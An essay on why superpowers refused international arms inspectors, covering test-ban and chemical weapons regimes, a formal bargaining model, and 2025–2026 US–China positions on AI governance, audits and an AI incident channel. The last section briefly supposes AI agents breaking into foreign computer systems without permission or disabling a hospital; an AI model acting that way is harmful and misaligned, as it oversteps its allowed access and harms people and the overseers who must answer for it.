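China ratified the convention in 1997. It declared former production plants but no stockpile, so it had fewer weapons for inspectors to see than either superpower. It also stood to gain from international inspectors, because the Japanese army had left large numbers of chemical shells in China at the end of the Second World War. The convention obliges Japan to destroy them, and the OPCW verifies the work.

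### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. Its monitoring system resembles the one the superpowers failed to agree on between 1958 and 1963, but without the resident foreign staff. The planned network of more than 300 stations and laboratories is designed to detect tremors, sound waves in the air and the oceans, and radioactive particles.

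Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), host states own and run the monitoring stations, while an international secretariat supervises the network. The old objection was that a technician could tamper with the records of his own country's test. The treaty addresses this by funding procedures to authenticate the data. A state that silenced its own stations could also fail to hide a test, since instruments in neighbouring countries would still record the tremor.

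The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses it and makes everything, including the raw recordings, available to every member. A small country with no seismologists gets the same data as the United States. Each government takes responsibility for how it uses the data. The secretariat can report that a tremor occurred at a certain place and depth, but it doesn't declare that a state has tested a bomb. The large powers can also rely on their own satellites and sensors, because the treaty allows members to use national technical means as long as they respect international law.

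A government that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection, based on data from the network, its own national technical means or both. The request goes to an Executive Council of 51 members from six regions. At least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen with regard to their nuclear capabilities, so the main powers are likely to be members. The inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour, so 22 members can block it by voting against it or abstaining. Under the chemical weapons rule, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

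China had pressed for a higher threshold than a simple majority of 26, and the compromise was 30. It also opposed inspections based on national intelligence, which only a few countries could collect in quantity, but lost that argument. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) says that in 1996 the five nuclear powers were making deals with one another on important parts of the treaty's scope and verification, while non-nuclear states tried to influence the preamble. The nuclear powers largely designed the inspectorate they accepted.

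The council keeps control of the inspectors after they arrive. The inspectors must report within 25 days, and a majority of the council can then end the inspection. They also need a majority vote before they can drill for samples. An inspection can last 60 days, and the council can add up to 70 more. According to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, the inspected state may take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect its national security, but may not use this right to hide a violation. If the treaty's members conclude that a state has broken it, they can suspend that state's rights, recommend joint measures against it or refer the matter to the United Nations, where the nuclear powers can use their vetoes.

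The stations and the data centre already operate, but the inspection rules have never applied. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. The American Senate rejected it in October 1999. China signed it in 1996, weeks after its last test, and has not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. The three governments have shown that they will host sensors and share the data, but none has yet had to let in a team to look for evidence of a test.

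### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy the banned items, except the nuclear ones, which it left to the IAEA. UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and relied on national intelligence agencies for advice about where to look.

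The United States wanted to disarm Iraq, but it was also running a covert campaign to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. UNSCOM was useful for both. The CIA was reportedly in contact with coup plotters during inspection visits, and American newspapers wrote early in 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications.

Coe and Vaynman, who draw mainly on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, explain that the sites inspectors needed to see were often the ones used to protect Saddam. His palaces were large and numerous enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and a visitor could learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping him safe, so inspectors could not question its staff about the programmes without learning something about his bodyguards.

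Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces, the Special Security Office or similar places. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested Saddam might also fear for his regime.

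Iraq hid weapons programmes in the early years, including most of its biological weapons work, which it concealed until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. But the American investigation after the 2003 invasion found that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no banned weapons left, though it planned to resume the work once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without the danger to his regime, Saddam would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and that the war would not have happened. The recordings support the first claim better than the second. The United States wanted Saddam gone for several reasons, and it is hard to know whether a clean inspection report would have satisfied it.

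In principle, a third party could solve the transparency–security trade-off by looking at everything and reporting only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the third party to report cheating honestly and keep everything else secret. UNSCOM did not meet the secrecy condition. It had no intelligence service of its own, so it depended on governments that did, and those governments also supplied the inspectors with the most useful skills.

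In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors would be UN employees instead of officials on loan from their governments. Russia and China abstained. The reform addressed the inspectors' loyalties, but an intelligence service can still recruit a UN employee or bug the equipment.

Iraq had no veto and did not freely choose the terms of its inspections. The 1998 American law guards against much of what happened to Iraq by putting an FBI agent with each team and letting the president reject individual inspectors. Neither superpower would have signed a strategic arms treaty that let inspectors treat it as they treated Iraq. Still, a nuclear power had more to fear from an infiltrated inspectorate than a government as weak as Iraq's did.

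### Features of the accepted cases

None of these inspectorates counts weapons that a nuclear power intends to keep. The IAEA checks for nuclear weapons in countries that have promised not to have any. The OPCW monitored the superpowers as they destroyed all their chemical weapons, and the test-ban network detects nuclear explosions, not missiles in silos.

Banning a weapon was not enough to make the superpowers accept third-party inspectors. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of weapons, but Washington and Moscow verified it with their own officers. The United States had long been party to a ban on germ weapons, but in 2001 it refused international visits to its biological laboratories, partly to protect biodefence and commercial secrets. Foreign inspectors would find much less they could use in a depot of old nerve gas or a power station.

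Challenge inspections of chemical weapons don't fit this pattern well, because they could in principle reach any secret site. The two governments may have accepted these inspections because they expected them to be rare or could shield what was inside the sites. The 1998 law also gave the United States a way to avoid them.

The number of countries in a treaty also matters. Two governments can inspect each other, but the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need more than 18,000 bilateral arrangements to cover every pair, and most members have no satellites. A treaty meant to bind nearly every country needs a common inspectorate, and the great powers had to accept some inspection themselves to persuade the others to join.

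Russia and the United States accepted international inspection of their chemical weapons on terms that let them ignore much of the pressure to comply. Both were supposed to finish destroying these weapons by 29 April 2012, a deadline that the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had already extended for them. Russia finished more than five years late and the United States more than eleven. The OPCW's inspectors kept verifying the work, and the members let both countries finish without a penalty.

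## What best explains the refusal?

The superpowers accepted international inspectors mostly where they could learn little of military use, which suggests that the superpowers refused inspectors elsewhere to protect secrets. Coe and Vaynman's formal model is the most exact version of this explanation. It accounts well for when the superpowers opened their bases and which weapons they limited, but does much less to explain why, once they had agreed to inspections, each preferred the other's officers to a neutral body.

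### The bargain

Coe and Vaynman ask why two states that can foresee the outcome of an arms race rarely agree on that outcome at once and save the money. They think the common answer, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its good behaviour can let its rival inspect its arms.

In their model, state A watches and state B may arm. For the Cold War, A could be the United States and B the Soviet Union, though Coe and Vaynman also solve a version in which both states arm and watch. The two states bargain in rounds over all their disputes. In each round, A either makes an offer or starts a conflict, which can mean anything from a matching build-up or sanctions to an invasion. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to spend money on a new weapon. If B does, A may or may not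 find out by the next round, but A never detects a weapons programme that does not exist.

Under a deal, B does not arm and A gives it better terms in return. If A catches B arming, the better terms stop. The figures below are invented for illustration. The disputed matters are worth 1 in every round, and each round counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, so they are worth 10 in all.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
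|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next round compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one round of effort produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| k | Cost to B of one round of effort | 0.076 |
| τc | Chance that A, watching from outside, catches B in a given round | to be found |
| WnB | What B could get from a conflict once it has the weapon | 7.5 |
| VpB | What B gets if A catches it and the deal ends | 4.8 |
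| VpA | What A gets if the deal ends | 4.8 |
| S | The surplus: what a deal saves the two states together | 0.4 |

The surplus is 10 minus the two values of 4.8, or 0.4. It equals the present value of the cost of the arms programme that the deal prevents, since B would otherwise pay 0.076 a round until it succeeded.

### How much A must see

A deal that relies only on A's own means of watching is possible if, and only if:

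δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[WnB − VpB]

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. B gives up 0.076 now for a one-in-ten chance of raising its value from 4.8 to 7.5 in the next round. That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.7, or 0.243, so the net gain is 0.167.

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating. The most A can offer B for good behaviour is the whole surplus from the next round on, worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. B loses it if the programme succeeds, because A then sees the weapon, or if the programme fails and A detects the attempt. The two sides are equal when 0.36 × (0.1 + 0.9τc) = 0.167, which gives τc ≈ 0.40. If A has less than about a 40 per cent chance of catching B in any one round, B will cheat, so A will not sign.

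This minimum is very sensitive to the cost of arming. If k falls to 0.05, cheating becomes more tempting, which by itself would raise the minimum to about 0.48. But a deal also saves less when arming is cheaper, so the surplus shrinks to about 0.26 and the minimum rises to about 0.79. A quicker arms programme or a more decisive weapon also raises it. A ban therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons each, because one hidden bomb matters more when nobody else has any. The Baruch Plan required enough monitoring for a ban, while the agreements of 1972 needed only enough to check a ceiling.

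Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without providing for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one. The powers could not agree to limit aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from civil to military aircraft, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men, so outsiders could not tell how strong a country was. Inspectors might have been able to tell, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain did not want them at home.

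### How much A may learn

If A cannot see enough from outside, B can let inspectors in. This raises the chance of detection, but it may also teach A something useful for a war or an arms race. The model therefore needs one more quantity, WoA, which is what A could get from a conflict while B is open to inspection. A deal with inspections must meet a second condition as well as a version of the first:

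1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

VcB is what B gets with no deal, again 4.8. The right side is the total of 10. The terms on the left other than the 1 and δWoA add up to what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and starting to arm, about 4.49. The 1 is the value of the current round, which the two states have already divided, because A can exploit what it learns only in the next round. The condition becomes 1 + 0.9 × WoA + 4.49 ≤ 10, so WoA is at most about 5.01.

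Above that figure, no division of the total satisfies both states. A would need such generous terms to refrain from using what it had learned that B would do better to close its bases and arm. B expects this, so it refuses to let the inspectors in.

Suppose that satellites catch cheating only 20 per cent of the time, and that a conflict would be worth 4.6 to A while B stays closed. Inspections could raise detection to 40 per cent. A deal is possible if they raise the value of a conflict only to 4.7, but not if they raise it to 5.2, which is above the ceiling of 5.01. A lighter schedule of visits may stay under the ceiling, but it must still catch enough cheating to make the agreement worth signing. If every schedule that does so also takes A's value above 5.01, no agreement is possible. The minimum detection rate can itself change once inspections make conflict attractive to A, because A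 can then punish cheating by attacking a rival it knows better.

The severity of the trade-off depends on how closely inspectors must look and what else they will see. Visiting a military factory in a country that conceals the state of its economy and its army's morale may reveal a great deal, even if the inspectors ask about only one weapon, while visiting a privately owned plant in a country with a free press reveals little. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk limited such disclosure by measuring one part of a missile and showing little else.

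In their conclusion most relevant to third parties, Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. B could accept inspections thorough enough to expose any programme immediately. A could then respond at least as well as it could without a deal, and both would save the cost of the arms race.

### An inspector who reports one word

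In principle, a third party could bring about that world by seeing everything but telling A only whether B was complying. In the model, the chance of detection would rise while WoA stayed the same, so the ceiling would no longer matter.

Coe and Vaynman give two reasons why this may fail in practice. First, A may doubt the third party's impartiality and expect it to keep quiet about cheating. In the example, suppose the agency would discover nine programmes in ten, but A expects it to report only four in ten of its discoveries. A's effective detection rate is then 36 per cent, below the floor of 40, so A would not sign. Second, B may fear that A will penetrate the agency and obtain everything its staff have seen, as the CIA reportedly did with the UN teams in Iraq. The visits would then help A as much as visits by A's own officers.

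Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, set the same two requirements, which conflict. A state that suspects the agency of favouring its rival will ask to see the evidence behind a report favourable to that rival, but the agency has promised to withhold it. Mixed staffing does not fully solve the problem. The test-ban negotiators of 1959 and 1960 came close to dividing posts between the two alliances, which would have given each side colleagues it could believe but also let the other side's staff see the evidence.

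Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that states often know about violations but stay silent to protect their intelligence sources, and that international organisations with effective confidentiality systems can reduce this problem. A government could then show an agency its satellite photographs without showing them to the accused state. But this applies to evidence a state chooses to share. Letting an agency's staff into a missile base is much riskier, and the state cannot take back what they have seen.

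An agency that reported only one word would also have to judge compliance itself, since the governments would have no evidence of their own from the sites. This arrangement would protect secrets best, but it would take away the superpowers' role in judging compliance, which was the role both tried hardest to keep.

### Perhaps one side never wanted a deal

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the technical problem of inspection comes second to whether two rivals want an agreement enough to make concessions for it. They want one only when their leaders expect serious consequences without it. In his account, it took the Cuban missile crisis to make leaders fully recognize the danger of nuclear war. Leaders also fear that a rival will read eagerness as weakness and demand concessions in some other dispute.

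The Baruch Plan is the best evidence for this view. No inspection scheme, however discreet, would have given Stalin much reason to stop his bomb programme or Baruch's circle much reason to give up the American lead. The timing of the first test-ban treaty also fits, since the two governments signed it less than a year after the Cuban crisis.

Reluctance to make a deal can explain why there was nothing to inspect before 1972, but it explains the period from 1972 to 1991 least well. By then both governments wanted limits badly enough to sign several treaties, and they still did not invite a third party to check them.

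Coe and Vaynman reply to the related argument that American leaders resisted limits because they believed in nuclear superiority. They say that even a state that wants to be ahead should prefer to get there as cheaply as possible, so the belief alone cannot prevent a deal. This holds in the model, where B can compensate A with concessions of any size on other disputes. Real governments find that much harder. It is not clear what Stalin could have offered Truman in 1946 that would have been worth giving up the American monopoly. Weisiger gives the present-day example that American officials would not want to obtain arms control by conceding anything that improved Russia's chances of winning in Ukraine.

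### Hawks, doves and generals

Other scholars accept that fear of spies sometimes held up negotiations but think political disagreement within each country did more damage. Coe and Vaynman count among them Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a 1999 book on the politics of verification. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* shows why better instruments may not end domestic disagreement. Whether verification is "adequate" and how far to trust the other party are political questions, and groups with different interests will answer them differently whatever the technology can do.

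This explains the end of the test-ban talks better than the model does, since the final bargaining over the number of inspections depended partly on what the Senate would accept. Soviet officials also had their own reasons for secrecy. Egel and Vaynman write that, early in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own people doubt the system's authority, regardless of any military threat.

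Coe and Vaynman answer that the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy underlies these quarrels. They say hawks and doves disagree about how tempting cheating is and how easily it can be detected. If inspections revealed no secrets, the two governments could settle the quarrel by adopting whatever level of monitoring the most suspicious group demanded.

The answer works for sceptics who want more certainty, but not for those who ask for inspections in order to be refused, as some American hard-liners reportedly did before the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. No level of monitoring would have satisfied them, because they objected to the treaty itself. The answer also does not cover a regime that fears embarrassment at home. The model can include a fear of being overthrown, which is how Coe and Vaynman treat Saddam Hussein, but an official who wants to hide waste from his superiors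 is not worried about how his country would fare in a war.

Domestic politics explains the long-run pattern less well. Both superpowers kept third parties away from their missiles for over forty years, under leaders with very different views, and the Soviet Union had no opposition party or independent legislature for most of that time. The United States also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives international inspectors a right to visit any site, although Congress wrote exceptions into US law. Domestic politics can account for those exceptions, but we have to consider the purposes of the weapons to explain why Washington accepted an international inspectorate for chemical weapons and not for missiles.

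### Two states do not need an agency

A third-party inspectorate may be the wrong tool for a pair of great powers. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) argues that whether a treaty has a strong central monitor or almost none depends on whether governments want to protect the people a violation would harm, and on whether those people can easily detect the violation.

In trade, for example, an exporter notices a foreign barrier at once and complains to its government, which takes up the case, so the trade organisation does not need to search for violations. Victims of human rights abuses also know what has happened to them, but their own governments are often responsible, so private groups collect the evidence. With secret weapons, the potential victims are governments, which want the information but may feel no effect until it is too late, so someone has to look for violations.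 Dai argues that when a treaty has many members, they save money by having one body do this for all of them, and cites the inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Dai focuses on treaties with many members and mentions only in passing that states could monitor each other instead. But the argument can be applied to the superpowers. Two states have only each other to monitor, so a joint agency saves them almost nothing. Each would pay for reports that it would want to check with its own satellites anyway. Dai also cites research finding that the expectation of retaliation helped some American–Soviet agreements hold without formal enforcement, so an agency would have little to do after reporting.

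Abbott (1993), in *Trust but Verify*, studied the main arms control treaties of the previous thirty years and distinguished two ways of producing information. In verification, a term Abbott uses more narrowly than usual, a state seeks information about others, for example through satellite photographs. In assurance, a state supplies information about itself, for example by exchanging missile data. Two states can do both without a third party's help. The superpowers wrote national technical means into five agreements of the 1970s, which SIPRI lists as the ABM Treaty, the SALT I interim agreement, SALT II and two agreements on underground explosions.

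This explanation fits part of the earlier record. The United States pressed hardest for an international body when it could see least of the Soviet Union, and lost interest as its satellites improved. Soviet officials never had the same need because they were watching a much more open country. But satellites could not count warheads, and neither government turned to an international body to count them after Russia stopped the New START inspections.

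### Votes and penalties

The last explanation is that the superpowers objected to an inspectorate's power over them, regardless of what its inspectors might see. An inspectorate that decides by majority vote can send inspectors against a member's wishes, publish an accusation or start the process of punishing it. In 1963 the American disarmament agency listed Soviet dislike of such authority as a secondary motive, after military secrecy.

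The best evidence that the superpowers objected to being judged by outsiders is Khrushchev's 1961 demand for three administrators, which would not have hidden a Soviet base from an inspector already inside it. The United States showed a similar preference in 1988, when Shultz refused to let outside scientists settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Fear of espionage explains very little of that refusal, because the dispute was about the law and the building was no longer much of a secret.

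Yet negotiators can design an inspectorate that cannot outvote or punish anyone, and the test-ban negotiators had largely done so by 1962. The two sides still could not agree on the number of visits, and Soviet officials kept complaining of espionage. For chemical weapons, the superpowers have accepted challenge inspections that no single government can block.

### Sorting the cases

The refusal of inspectors and the refusal of third parties need separate explanations. A rival's officer is the greatest risk to secrecy, because his government will soon know whatever he has seen. A neutral agency would be no worse even if the rival had bribed its entire staff. If secrecy had been their only concern, the superpowers should have admitted neutral inspectors first and each other's officers later, if at all, but they admitted each other's officers first.

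Secrecy may still be part of the reason, because a mixed staff could pass weapon designs to several countries, and a state that suspects an agency of leaking has nobody to retaliate against. Under the INF Treaty, each side had inspectors at the other's factory, so either could respond to abuse by making life difficult for the other's inspectors. But the other explanations account for more of the choice of bilateral inspection. With only two parties, a joint agency saved little, each government trusted its own inspectors most, and each wanted to judge compliance for itself.

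| Case | What explains most | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946–48 | Neither side wanted the deal enough | Soviet fear of foreign staff |
| Aerial and ground inspection, 1950s | The transparency–security trade-off, because Soviet forces were weak and hidden | Soviet officials' habits of secrecy |
| Test-ban talks, 1958–63 | The trade-off, for the visits | Fear of being outvoted, for the organisation; the Senate, for the final numbers |
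| SALT I, 1972 | Each side could monitor for itself | Both sides now wanted limits |
| INF and START inspections, 1987–91 | A milder trade-off, for letting inspectors in | Two parties had no need of an agency and wished to judge for themselves |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89 | Wish to control the compliance judgement | Politics in Washington and Soviet reluctance to lose face |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | The trade-off, for biodefence and commercial secrets | Doubt that visits would find anything; loss of control over who was inspected |

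Coe and Vaynman test their model on Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War, and calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The model also predicts more clearly than any other explanation which weapons rivals will be able to limit. But it assumes that an act either breaks the deal or does not, and the radar does not fit that assumption. Coe and Vaynman allow for mistaken alarms and think a modest number would not change their results. The American satellites were right about the radar, though, and the two governments still argued about what the treaty meant. The model has no equivalent of a judge, so it cannot explain why the two governments refused to have one.

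Their comparison of the 1964 freeze proposal with SALT I is also weaker than it looks. Coe and Vaynman argue that the freeze failed and SALT I succeeded because the United States put spy satellites into orbit in between. But they date SALT I to 1979, seven years too late, and the United States recovered its first satellite film in 1960, well before it proposed the freeze. Satellites did improve during the 1960s, and the switch from limiting missiles to limiting launchers made their photographs more useful, so a weaker version of the argument holds. But the Soviet Union was also building missiles during those years. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in its inferiority, and by 1972 it had mostly caught up. Soviet reluctance to accept a bad deal explains the difference between the two negotiations about as well as better monitoring does.

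The largest difficulty is that nobody can measure how much an inspection would help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman rely on what officials said at the time, which is sounder than inferring a severe trade-off from the refusal itself. But those officials were guessing, and the Soviet guesses changed between 1983 and 1987, when a new leadership stopped accepting its generals' assessment of the danger. Domestic politics may have mattered most in deciding whose estimate of the risk a government believed. Officers who wanted to keep inspectors out had reason to rate the risk high, while a leader who wanted more control over those officers had reason to rate it low.

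## What do the United States and China now say about international control of AI?

The United States and China have not agreed on any limits on AI for inspectors to check, so they have not yet reached the point at which the Cold War rivals argued over inspectors. The American government opposes international control of AI in principle. The Chinese government supports a role for the United Nations, but its main proposals do not include inspectors. In 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

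Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI. American officials who use the term usually mean AI in general.

### Washington's position

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A month earlier the General Assembly had agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither could inspect or regulate anyone, so Kratsios was objecting to much more than inspection.

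Trump took the same position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had bad elements that needed careful management.

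CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington that September, Trump told journalists that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He was talking about integration with China rather than inspection, but the same reasoning would also be a reason to keep Chinese or international inspectors out of American laboratories. In 1946 the United States had a larger lead in atomic weapons and still proposed international control, in the Baruch Plan, though only by slow stages.

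Trump has, however, made one proposal for international verification. In his speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025, he said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by building "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and he hoped the UN could help. The convention has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a 2001 protocol that would have created them. Trump did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it, or whether anyone would visit a laboratory. The American and Chinese accounts of the 2026 summits do not list it among the results. In any case, the proposal would have used AI for verification without placing any limit on AI itself.

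### Auditors at home

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to make sure they do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that any faults are fixed.

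The accord is voluntary. The signatories agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they did not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, and will work out standards among themselves.

The auditor is a third party in that it is independent of the company, but it reports to the company's own board, which must also make sure the company acts on the findings. None of the four steps requires a company to send the findings to the American government or a foreign one. A Chinese official could learn from the accord that an American laboratory had made promises, but not whether it was keeping them.

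US domestic rules on AI may become stricter. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that Illinois already requires safety audits, that California has a new process for approving AI auditors, and that Congress is considering a bill that includes independent third-party evaluation. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analysis by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. A Congress that required audits would give Washington information it could exchange with Beijing, but the president would still decide whether to exchange it.

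### Beijing's proposals

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The initiative supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI, and it called for a system of testing and assessment based on AI systems' levels of risk. It did not propose that foreigners or international officials carry out the tests or check the results.

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Xi Jinping promoted it that November at the APEC summit in South Korea, which Trump left before the leaders' session. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi said the organisation could set governance rules, boost cooperation and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai.

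An organisation with these aims would write standards and spread access to the technology. Its members could later agree to add inspectors, but Xi's reported remarks did not mention that possibility. China has offered less on inspection than Molotov did in November 1946, when he proposed special inspection bodies for atomic energy.

Xi's most consistent public demand is that people stay in control of AI. At the White House in September, he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to ensure this. In Shenzhen he asked for closer coordination against safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned that the technology could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

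The clearest statement that China rejects a slowdown comes from Trump. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (AFP, in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In his remarks during the visit, Xi neither confirmed this nor called for a slowdown. A commentary on the dialogue in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence policy website, quotes China's latest five-year plan as telling the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", which is hard to reconcile with any wish to hold back.

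China's record on nuclear weapons gives little reason to expect it to invite inspectors. It has accepted international inspectors for civil nuclear plants and chemical weapons, but it has never agreed to limit its nuclear warheads or missiles, and no foreign inspector has counted them. When the United States pressed it to join talks with Russia in 2020, Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, answered that China would gladly take part if the Americans first cut their arsenal to the size of China's. In July 2024 China suspended its arms control consultations with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

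The official Chinese reason is that the American and Russian arsenals are many times larger. Many Western analysts infer that China also shares the Soviet motive of the 1950s, which was to hide a small force from attack, but Chinese officials rarely say so plainly. The reason may also be weakening, because China has been building up its arsenal quickly.

### How the two governments came to talk

Xi and President Biden held the first high-level discussion of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. They authorised talks, which began in Switzerland in 2024 and went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended, who said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to American export controls on technology.

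In Peru in November 2024, the two presidents agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command. Either government could use AI to detect incoming missiles and warn its president without breaking the agreement, because the president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, that changed in spring 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Before Xi's visit in September, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI-related security incidents. Bessent said that moving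 "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. A few days later, Trump told reporters he did not want to open up.

### The September agreement

The White House announced the results on 25 September and the Chinese government a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side. Both provide for a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange in November, and for "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording is so similar that officials from the two countries probably negotiated it together. The main difference is the dialogue's name. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

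The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It also left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek technology publication InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, getting into computer systems in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo said each government would first need to require its own companies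 to report serious incidents to it. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one told the other.

A channel of this kind depends on what each government says about itself. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory disabled an American hospital, the Americans could examine the damage and perhaps trace the attack, but they would have to take Beijing's word on whether it was an accident and whether the laboratory had switched the agent off. The Standing Consultative Commission was just as private, but its members could check what they heard against satellite photographs and a treaty, whereas the AI channel has no treaty.

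A War on the Rocks commentary classes the agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that gives rivals more information about each other without limiting what they may build. It notes that the agreement has no verification or enforcement. The closest Cold War parallel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The two countries later added centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, and in 2013 extended their use to cyber incidents. President Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures can help in a crisis, but governments can easily drop them, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement.

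### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next round to include, besides the incident channel, an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

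Exchanging testing methods would be the closest thing to verification in the dialogue. If American and Chinese laboratories used the same tests, each government could at least understand what the other meant when it called a model safe. But neither could run its tests on the other's models, so the exchange would still be some way from verification.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department issued new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Chinese account of the meeting still promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet published its own account when the article appeared.

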